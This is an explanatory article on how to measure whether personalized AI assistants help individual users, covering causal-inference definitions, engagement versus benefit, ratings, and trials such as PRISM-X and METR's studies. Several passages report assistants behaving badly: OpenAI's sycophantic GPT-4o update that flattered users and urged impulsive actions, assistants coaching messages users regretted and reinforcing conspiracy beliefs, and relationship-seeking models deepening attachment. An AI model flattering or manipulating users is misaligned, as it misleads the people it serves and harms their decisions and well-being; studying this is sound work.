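# Measuring Whether Personalized AI Assistants Help the Individual User

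## What it means for personalization to help one person

Personalizing an AI assistant means changing its behavior based on information about the particular user. The assistant is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to requests in ordinary language. A generic assistant is the same program without information about the user. Personalization has spread quickly through commercial products. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems that now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Developers offer the feature as a way to make an assistant more useful to each person. Whether it does so is a question about cause and effect, similar to medicine's long-standing question of whether a drug that helps patients on average will help a particular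 patient.

### Three ways to personalize an assistant

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an article about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a work trip to Singapore that ends with a few free days. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the usual sights around Marina Bay and Chinatown. With memory, it uses the user's earlier mentions of wildlife photography, hotels with strong air conditioning and quiet dinners, and sets aside a whole day for a bird park and a night safari.

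Memory of past conversations is the kind of personalization that requires the least effort from the user. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, saved individual facts, mostly when the user told it to. Since April 2025, a background process has also used the chat history to build its own profile of the user. OpenAI released a stronger version of that process in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). OpenAI says the memory can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the account.

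A profile placed in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, does a similar job more openly. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes "custom instructions", where users write down their role and their preferred tone and format. These instructions then apply to every new conversation, so the traveler could state the need for air conditioning there once. Someone else can also write the profile. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn each participant's survey answers into a short description, so that a score of 4 out of 5 became a phrase such as "often stays on task".

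Training on the user's own ratings changes the model itself, without anyone having to put the preference into words. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ratings that people in many countries gave to model answers in 2023. For each person, the researchers trained a short string of numbers, as long as ten word fragments, which the software puts in front of that person's requests. They also adjusted the model's shared parameters at the same time. A traveler who kept rating short itineraries above long ones would start to receive short ones.

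All of these methods can misjudge the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that no single technique is best. Demographic profiles invite stereotypes. Software that searches past information may pick out items that merely share words with the request. Training needs a lot of data about one person and can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

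OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory by checking whether it recalls facts about the user, follows stated preferences and accounts for the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores, with recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These scores show that ChatGPT adapts to users more reliably than it did. But a travel plan can follow every remembered preference and still make for a worse trip, so benefit to the user has to be defined separately.

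### Potential outcomes and the effect on one user

The usual definition starts from potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the result a user would have under one version of the assistant, whether or not they received it. Take any outcome on which higher is better, say a score for how well a user completes a task. Write Yᵢ(1) for the score that user i would reach with the personalized assistant and Yᵢ(0) for the score with the generic one. The individual effect is the difference:

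τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

The effect of personalization on a user is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. *Averaged versus individualized* (Serpico and Maziarz, 2023) defines a drug's effect on a patient in the same way. A user who writes reports faster than last month may be faster only because of a month's practice.

Two other quantities are means of individual effects. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over users. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average effect among users with the same recorded characteristics, such as age or experience. It is written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where X is the characteristics and x is the values these users share.

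The notation requires "version 1" to be one definite thing. *Causal Inference* (2025) calls this requirement consistency, meaning that the result we observe for a person who received version 1 must equal that person's potential outcome under version 1. Obesity is a classic example of a badly defined treatment, because people become obese in many ways with different consequences for their health. "Memory switched on" is also somewhat badly defined, because the memory holds little in the first week and a great deal in the fortieth. We can therefore learn little about either week from an experiment on the other.

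Only one of the two potential outcomes occurs on any single occasion. The traveler takes either the trip planned with memory or the one planned without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) traces the name to a 1986 paper by Paul Holland.

An assistant can produce both answers within seconds, and a user can compare them. Participants in PRISM-X, for example, talked with four models side by side. Such a comparison shows which answer the user prefers, but the result that matters often comes later, after the user has acted. Because the user has read both answers, that result may differ from what would have happened if they had read only one. Having the user ask again a week later doesn't solve this, because they remember the first answer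 and their circumstances may have changed.

Comparing two people can't show how a treatment affects either of them. Serpico and Maziarz quote an illustration by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a coin toss decides which of two heart-attack patients receives the drug lidocaine. With or without the drug, one patient is certain to die within 72 hours and the other is certain to survive. The drug affects neither of them, but it will appear to have saved or killed the patient who received it, depending on the coin toss. With many patients, random assignment tends to balance the mild and severe cases, so the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the drug's average effect, but not its effect on each patient.

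Even for one person the effect need not be a single number. Detailed answers may help on a quiet Sunday and get in the way an hour before a deadline. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, separate the layers with a model that, slightly simplified, gives the effect for user i on occasion t as

τᵢₜ = τ + a·xᵢ + b·uᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here τ is the average effect in the population, xᵢ is a recorded characteristic, uᵢ is a lasting characteristic that nobody recorded, and eᵢₜ is whatever was specific to the occasion. Both characteristics have a mean of zero. The CATE is τ + a·xᵢ. The user's own average effect over many occasions is τ + a·xᵢ + b·uᵢ, and the effect on one occasion also includes eᵢₜ.

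One of these quantities can show a benefit while another shows harm. Bynum and colleagues simulated trials on data from New York City high schools, with schools in place of patients, and found this conflict for a high percentage of the schools. The intervention was imaginary, so the simulations show that the conflict can occur in realistic data, but not how common it is among users of assistants. A user deciding whether to keep memory switched on needs to know the average effect over occasions.

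### Four users and two styles of answer

An invented example shows how much results can differ between definitions. Four users each have one score out of ten with brief answers and another with detailed answers. The table shows both potential outcomes for every user, which no experiment can observe.

| User | Brief answers | Detailed answers | Individual effect of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | +2 |
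| B | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Mean | 5.75 | 5.75 | 0 |

Style makes a difference to all four users, but the average effect is zero, so a developer who saw only the bottom row might conclude that style doesn't matter. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes the same problem in medicine, where the average effect tends toward zero when two equally large groups respond in opposite ways, however large or careful the trial.

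Now match each user with the better style. A and B get detailed answers, C and D get brief ones, and the mean rises to (7 + 7 + 6 + 7) / 4 = 6.75. If the assistant gets every user wrong, the mean falls to (5 + 5 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 4.75. The gain from tailoring is the mean outcome when each user gets behavior fitted to them, minus the mean under the best single behavior for everyone. For perfect matching, Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, write it as

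E[max(Y(0), Y(1))] − max(E[Y(0)], E[Y(1)])

where 0 and 1 now stand for the brief and detailed styles. In the example it comes to 6.75 − 5.75 = 1 point. An assistant that picks the right style for each user with probability p averages 4.75 + 2p, so one that is right half the time achieves 5.75, no more than a generic assistant. Handing detailed answers to two users at random also gives 5.75 on average. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) proposes that kind of benchmark, random assignment in the same proportions, for judging any rule that allots treatments by personal characteristics.

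The effect of a style differs from the effect of personalization. Suppose the generic assistant answers everyone briefly and the personalized one gives each user the style that suits them best. A and B gain two points each. C and D gain nothing, because they would have received brief answers anyway. The average effect of personalization is +1, although half the users are no better off.

Variation between users does not guarantee that tailoring will help. If every detailed score in the table were three points higher, the individual effects would be +5, +5, +2 and 0. They would vary as much as before, but nobody would do better with brief answers, so the best policy would be detail for everyone. Galanter and colleagues make the general point that when the average effect is far from zero, an ideal rule may give everyone the same treatment even if individual effects vary. Tailoring helps only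 when there is a crossover interaction, meaning that one option is better for some users and worse for others.

The share of the possible one-point gain that an assistant can achieve depends on what information it has about its users. Suppose it has information on who is new to the subject, and A and B are the newcomers. The CATE of detail is then +2 for newcomers and −2 for the others, and a rule based on experience achieves the full gain. If it has only their ages, and A and D are the younger pair, the CATE is −0.5 for the younger pair and +0.5 for the older pair. The rule then gives A brief answers, although A would do two points better with detailed ones, and the four users average 6.0. Vegetabile constructs a similar population, in which the CATE is +1 for every value of the recorded characteristic but individual effects vary widely. With that model's numbers, about 36% of people would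 do worse under the treatment.

A real trial would also reveal less than the table shows. It would give the two styles to different people and collect two lists of scores, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 4, 5, 7, 7, with no way to know which scores to pair. If people who score low with one style also score low with the other, these same lists imply a gain of only 0.25 points from perfect tailoring. Galanter and colleagues give a general formula that uses the means and variances of such lists to set an upper limit on the gain. When the two means are equal, the limit is half the sum of the two standard deviations, about 1.06 points here. Such a limit can rule out a large benefit before anyone spends money looking for predictors, but it cannot establish that the benefit exists.

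### Four claims that need different evidence

"Personalization helps" can mean at least four things, and support for one often gets passed off as support for another.

Saying that personalization helps a person can mean that it helps people on average. The evidence for that is a comparison that randomizes who gets which version, or in what order, and whose versions differ only in the tailoring. In PRISM-X, participants rated the model trained on their own feedback 5.78 points above the generic model on a 100-point scale. Most of that gain did not come from tailoring, because a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings was already 4.33 points above the generic one. The individual model's advantage over the pooled model was 1.46 points. Ratings can also change with repeated use. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 participants sought advice from an assistant on five consecutive days,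 and their views of its usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. The sections "Choosing an outcome that measures benefit" and "Choosing what to compare a personalized assistant with" discuss the two choices behind such a trial.

A different claim is that the effects differ between users, which a wide spread of scores does not show. Serpico and Maziarz treat the variance of outcomes in a trial as a measure of how much individual responses differ. Galanter and colleagues had warned against this inference because scores also vary through measurement error and through differences between people that are unrelated to the treatment. To find lasting variation in the effect, researchers need many users who each receive both versions more than once. "Telling lasting differences between users from noise" explains the analysis.

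A further claim is that we can tell in advance who will benefit. Supporting it requires a characteristic, recorded beforehand, that predicts the effect, and a check on users whose data weren't used to find the pattern. The record in depression treatment is discouraging. Galanter and colleagues describe many drugs and therapies that each work for some patients, but rules for choosing among them that have mostly turned out to be weak. Researchers may have had too few patients or predictors, or strong rules may not exist. "Testing claims that some groups of users benefit more" covers comparisons between groups, and "Predicting which users will benefit" covers how to estimate CATEs.

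Finally, someone may claim that personalization helped a particular user. An average effect cannot show this because, as *Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* points out, a treatment that works on average need not work for everyone. A CATE cannot show it either, as user A illustrates. The direct evidence comes from an n-of-1 trial, in which one person receives each version several times in random order (see "Running a controlled trial on a single user"). Such a trial could show that A does better with detailed answers even if no one knows why, but it would not tell us anything about B.

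Most users have only an impression to go on. They switch memory on, and after some weeks the assistant seems to help. Three other things could explain that impression. The first is engagement, because people may spend more time with a personalized assistant without being better off, like the learner in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* who keeps asking for direct answers when hints would teach more. The second is expectation, because believing that the assistant knows them may be enough to make people feel or do better. "Separating the effect of tailoring from the effect of believing in it" examines this placebo effect, and *Conducting research in individual patients* recognizes it in doctors' usual practice of trying a drug to see whether it works. The third is noise, because scores rise and fall by themselves, and a user who turned the feature on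 in a bad week would probably have had a better one next anyway.

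## Choosing an outcome that measures benefit

The formulas for the individual effect and the gain from tailoring work with any outcome where higher is better. If researchers choose minutes of use, they estimate the effect of personalization on minutes of use, which may not matter to the user. A larger sample can make that estimate more precise, but it doesn't make minutes of use a better measure of benefit.

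The usual outcomes differ in how directly they measure benefit. Time spent and messages sent are the least direct, but software records them automatically for every user. The most direct are changes in how someone's life is going, which take weeks to appear and have many causes besides the assistant. Other outcomes fall between these in both relevance and convenience.

### Time and messages

Engagement is only loosely related to how much an assistant benefits its user. The argument for using it as an outcome is that people tend to return to things they find useful. But good personalization can lower engagement, because a user whose assistant already has their job, software and preferred format on record needs fewer messages to get a usable answer. Engagement can also rise while the user gains nothing or is left worse off.

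*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which use can rise while benefit falls. Its example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest what they want, or may be making it harder for them to stop when they hoped to. Refilling an empty salad bowl would carry less risk of this.

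The model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which weighs the visit against other uses of the time. The user sees a stream of items such as posts or videos. After each one, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". When it does, the user continues regardless of what the reflective self prefers. The reflective self stays interested after each item with probability q, and while it is interested, an item is worth v̄ on average. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W.

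A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there, for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W on each. After that, impulse alone keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, at a loss of W on each. Adding the phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self never starts the visit, so both quantities are zero. The table shows the formulas' results for invented numbers, with W = 1 and v̄ = 1.6.

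| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

A company that records only the length of visits cannot distinguish the last two rows. If it kept increasing the content's moreishness, visits would grow from five items to eight, and then the user would quit just past p = 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes use leaves the user with no benefit.

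Content that is more moreish can also be better. Suppose v̄ rises with p as v̄ = 1.6 + 0.8p. The benefit then rises from 3 to a peak of 4 at p = 0.5 and falls to zero near p = 0.87, where a visit lasts about 11.5 items. Engagement is a good guide to benefit only up to the peak, and finding out whether the peak has been passed requires information from outside the usage data.

The model describes a feed. It fits open-ended conversation better than a request for a spreadsheet formula, which, unlike a feed, has a natural end. In such conversation, personalization could raise p by supplying the follow-up questions that a particular user finds hardest to ignore.

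### Thumbs-up and other ratings

A rating at least records the user's opinion, but usually of how an answer looks at the moment of reading. Such ratings misled OpenAI in April 2025. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a tendency to please that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

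Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. The results were favorable, and so were most of the company's automated tests, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It went with the users' response over the testers' concerns and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was changing the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

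The user test could not have caught the problem, because a flattering model can do well on all the measures it used. Participants in PRISM-X also gave sycophancy higher ratings. Personalization does not obviously solve this. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, notes that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, which is a reason to adapt to each of them. But an assistant that adapts to one user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn to flatter that user in particular. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

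### Willingness to pay

Asking people what they would give up to keep a tool makes them weigh it against other things they want. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers such a question in a survey of 349 people. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month.

METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay the amount they named. A language model estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents named sums above their estimated salary. Employers also capture much of the value of faster work, so an employee's own offer may be a poor measure of it. METR suggests that a better survey would actually take the tools away from some respondents for a month.

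To measure the benefit of personalization, researchers have to ask what people would pay for memory alone, with the generic assistant available either way. The amount someone would pay for the whole assistant is little evidence of what its memory adds. Even with the narrower question, people may pay to keep something because they would miss it, though it no longer does them much good.

### Task performance

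Researchers can measure how long the work took, how many errors it contained, and how well it scored. These measures don't rely on users' impressions of how much the assistant helped them, which can be badly wrong.

The best-known demonstration is a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

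These developers were fairly good judges of time in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They misjudged the difference that AI made. That difference is an individual effect, which is hard to judge because a person experiences only one of the two outcomes being compared, either with AI or without it.

The slowdown is out of date. The developers in that trial used early-2025 tools and worked on large projects they already knew well. METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% among developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer, and by an estimated 4% among new recruits, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

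METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. A trial of memory could underestimate its benefit for the same reason, since the users who rely on memory most would be the least willing to spend weeks without it.

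Neither trial compared a personalized assistant with a generic one, but they show that a user's sincere report of having been helped, even after many hours of use, is no substitute for a measurement.

Performance measures are also incomplete. Speed, for example, does not reflect the quality of the work, the effort it took or whether it was worth doing. Some developers in the follow-up said that their code or documentation differed depending on whether they had AI, and some in the first trial found work with AI less tiring. In METR's survey, the median reported speedup was three times, but the median reported increase in the value of work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher might, for instance, use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project.

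A learner can score well with the assistant's help and still have learned nothing, so the test should take place with the assistant switched off.

### Later regret or endorsement

Many answers can only be judged by what happens when the user acts on them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people use a chatbot to choose a product that met a given requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot had the product details. Half the participants used a chatbot trained to earn good ratings at the end of the conversation, and the other half used one trained to earn good ratings after a simulated outcome. A language model gave the ratings in both kinds of training.

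Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
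| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Judged by the first rating alone, the chatbots would have seemed equal. Users' immediate ratings can therefore miss a large difference when users can't check what the assistant told them. The shopping was imaginary, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with real purchases.

Regret has a weakness too, because the user must notice that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and similar distortions. Some of them ended relationships or lost money, yet most still held these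 beliefs and expressed no regret. Most would presumably have said yes if a researcher had asked whether they endorsed the assistant's influence.

Regretted or otherwise misaligned actions appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, and users adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so. A study that uses regret as its outcome therefore has to contact all participants, including those who have stopped using the assistant.

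### Well-being after several weeks

Two large British trials followed people for long enough to measure well-being, and both randomized personalization alongside other features of the assistant.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied assistants that behave like a friend. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous and eager to build a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cool and formal. The researchers chose a vector over written instructions because users can persuade a model to ignore instructions.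 They randomly assigned each participant to one of five vector settings, from −1 to +1.

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. A developer who tested the versions in a single session would have overstated the long-run difference in engagement almost threefold. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed, by 0.2 points on average over the month, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3.

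Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose in all conditions. The rise was steeper the more relationship-seeking the model was, even as people felt less understood by it. The researchers describe this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking". They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Return visits and willingness to pay seem more likely to reflect wanting than liking.

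Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. Relationship-seeking versions did not improve psychosocial health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent only with small effects. People felt slightly better right after talking with a warm version, but this effect faded over the weeks.

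The same trial tested memory as a separate factor by giving the model summaries of earlier conversations for half the participants. Those participants rated its recall at 84 out of 100, against 33 in the other half. Memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model, or on their psychosocial health, but it moved their view of the AI about 3 points from "tool" toward "friend". Memory is of little use in short daily chats on set topics, so the result may not hold for someone who uses an assistant to run a long project.

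*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested personalization where it seems more likely to matter. In the trial, 2,302 UK residents each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, in one of eight conditions. These conditions varied whether the model had safety-oriented instructions, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it received the participant's demographics and survey answers (a 2×2×2 design). The remaining participants, in a ninth condition, chatted about their hobbies.

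Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people given personalized advice said they had followed it, compared with 73.6% of those given non-personalized advice. Following advice helps only if the advice is good, and these figures are self-reported. The researchers therefore also combined a set of well-being questionnaires into one score. The changes in that score from the start of the study to follow-up compared as follows.

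| Comparison | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized advice minus non-personalized advice | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Personalized advice minus hobby chat | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| All advice minus hobby chat | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The first row's positive result for personalization is consistent with the last row's negative result for advice. If the hobby group is set at zero, personalized advice is also at about zero, and non-personalized advice, 0.05 lower, is at about −0.05. Half the advice conditions were personalized, so advice as a whole averages about −0.025, close to the −0.02 in the table. Personalized advice did better than non-personalized advice, but on average no better than chatting about hobbies.

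Luettgau and colleagues think that discussing a personal problem lowers well-being and that personalization reduces this effect. Right after the conversation, the advice groups were 0.09 below the hobby group, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't settle the matter. Only one condition in nine was a hobby chat, so comparisons with it are less precise, and the interval in the middle row still includes a gain of 0.05 over hobby chat.

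People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more at follow-up than people who did not. In the hobby group, the same gap was 0.17. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were ready to make changes would have improved anyway.

General well-being is the closest of these outcomes to what people ultimately care about, but it is also the least sensitive. A depression questionnaire probably won't detect the benefit to a user who now writes a weekly report in half the time. If well-being doesn't change, that is therefore weak evidence that an assistant doesn't help with a narrow task, but stronger evidence that an assistant meant to improve well-being isn't working.

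### When the assistant changes what users want

All outcomes that rely on a user's judgment assume that the user's standard of judgment stays the same, but an assistant can change it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants with relationship-seeking versions were more inclined after four weeks to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjustment for their initial answers. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the researchers found no such effect a month later. If a company then measured how well its assistant satisfied the desire for companionship, it would be measuring success at meeting a demand that the assistant had helped create.

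A change in the user's priorities can reverse which assistant scores better, as an invented example shows. In January, a student gives understanding the subject a weight of 0.7 and finishing quickly a weight of 0.3. With a generic assistant, the student would score 7 for understanding and 4 for speed. With a personalized assistant that has adapted to their impatience, they would score 4 and 8. By January's weights, the generic assistant wins, 6.1 to 5.2. Suppose that months of quick answers reverse the weights by June. The personalized assistant now wins, 6.8 to 4.9, and the student sincerely reports being better off.

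The preferences users had before the trial are not necessarily the right standard for judging benefit. People discover through experience that they care about something new, and a good teacher changes what students want. Researchers can record preferences before the trial, measure them again afterwards in every condition, and report the result by both sets of preferences. Because preferences drift anyway, only a difference in drift between randomized groups can be attributed to the assistant.

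### Who decides what counts as benefit

If users rate an assistant highly and a researcher concludes that they are no better off, the researcher seems to be substituting their own idea of a good life for the users'. The inconsistent-preference model is open to this objection because Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, yet some guests eat chips simply because they like them. In the four-week trial, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, and a month of pleasant conversation has some value even if loneliness scores don't change. On a related point, *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, but as a problem when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with their own values.

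Researchers can let each user choose the outcome before the trial starts. Someone who wants company can choose enjoyment, for which their own ratings are the right measure, while someone who wants to learn Spanish can choose a test. If a user's ratings later disagree with the outcome they chose, the conflict is between two of their own judgments, and the researcher has not overruled either. The user can still keep a feature that fails on the outcome they chose.

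This answers most of the objection but not all of it. The outcome a user chose in January doesn't automatically outweigh their judgment in June, when they are living with the result, and they may not have foreseen the most valuable use. Users can also choose outcomes that an assistant is unlikely to affect. And if every user picks a different outcome, researchers who want to pool the results need a common scale, such as each user's rating from 0 to 10 of progress toward their own goal. That brings back some of the weaknesses of ratings.

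### Choosing one primary outcome and one delayed check

A workable plan has one primary outcome, chosen by the user and available soon after each use, and one delayed check for harm or disappointment that the primary outcome would miss. For example, a consultant who writes a weekly client report might wonder whether to switch memory on.

1. Before the trial, the user writes down what they want from the assistant. The consultant wants to finish reports sooner without lowering their quality.
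2. Turn that into a number that someone can record in the same way with either version. Here it is the minutes from opening the client's brief to a draft fit to send. As in the trial by Becker and colleagues, the list of tasks should be final before chance decides which version each task gets. Otherwise the assistant may change which tasks the user takes on.
3. Ask how this number could improve while the user ended up worse off, and let the answer pick the delayed check. Quick reports may contain more mistakes, so the consultant counts the corrections that the client requests within two weeks. For personal advice, the check could be whether the user would make the same decision again. For companionship, it could be a loneliness questionnaire a month later.
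4. Make sure the check can be traced to one version. If the versions alternate from week to week, each correction still belongs to a particular report, but loneliness at the end of the month reflects both versions. An outcome of that kind needs much longer periods or separate groups of users.
5. Decide in advance how large a difference would matter and what each combination of results will mean. The consultant might keep memory on if it saves at least 20 minutes a report and corrections do not rise by more than one. Sticking to one primary outcome guards against luck. With ten unrelated outcomes, and a test for each that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.
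6. Collect the delayed check for every task, including those the user abandoned. Time spent and thumbs-up are still worth recording, because they may help to explain a result, but they should not decide it.

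## Choosing what to compare a personalized assistant with

An effect is a difference between two versions of an assistant, so its meaning depends on both. Suppose the consultant finishes reports 25 minutes sooner with memory on than with memory off. Memory may have saved time by supplying the client's preferred format. But the developer may also have told the version with memory to be more specific, or trained it to write longer answers. Those changes could also have saved time, and the developer could make them for all users without storing any information about them.

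### One assistant, several effects

The scores below are invented averages, out of ten, for five versions of one assistant.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.0 |
| Told to personalize, but with an empty profile | 6.3 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled feedback | 6.9 |
| Given another person's profile (scrambled) | 5.8 |
| Given the user's own profile | 7.1 |

Personalization raises the score by 1.1 points compared with the generic assistant, 0.8 compared with the empty profile, 0.2 compared with pooled feedback, and 1.3 compared with the scrambled profile. All four numbers are correct, but each measures something different because the baseline differs.

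The generic assistant is the right comparison for a user who can only turn personalization on or off. It is a weak comparison for a claim about tailoring, because the 1.1-point difference includes the effects of everything else the developer changed. An assistant with an empty profile has the same instructions as the personalized one but no information about the user. In this example, the instructions alone add 0.3 points.

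An assistant trained on pooled feedback learns what people in general like and follows the same rule for everyone. Such training is one way to look for the best single behavior, which is the benchmark for measuring the gain from tailoring. Here, the pooled assistant is the best version that ignores who the user is, so the gain from tailoring is only 0.2 points.

The best single behavior for all users can be very simple. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a recommender that works from a written profile of each user. For each of 200 users, it ranked one item the user had chosen against 99 they had never tried. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, it scored 0.542 when it saw the items' titles and 0.510 when it saw their descriptions. A list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, scored 0.697. A standard method that learns from patterns in all users'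 choices reached 0.806, so tailoring was possible with these data. The profile-based recommender might have looked like a small success if it had been compared only with guesswork.

### Tuning to one person or to everyone

PRISM-X, the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, included a generic model and a pooled one. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated answers from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to try four models:

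- a generic model, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B as released
- the same model trained on the ratings of everyone in the 2023 study
- the same model trained on those ratings together with a short string of numbers for each person, learned from that person's own ratings
- a model with a profile in its prompt, either basic demographic facts or those facts plus a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the person's stated preferences and past conversations

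Each participant held four conversations: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional well-being. They typed an opening message, saw one answer from each of four models under labels such as "Model A", and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. Nobody knew which model was which, and their positions on the screen varied at random.

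| Model | First choice | Rating, compared with generic (0 to 100) | Same, adjusted for length | Weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training accounts for most of the gain in ratings. The individual model beat the pooled model by 3.3 percentage points in first choices, a borderline statistically significant difference, and by 1.46 points in ratings. In the final rankings, it beat the pooled model in an estimated 51% of pairings (interval 49% to 53%).

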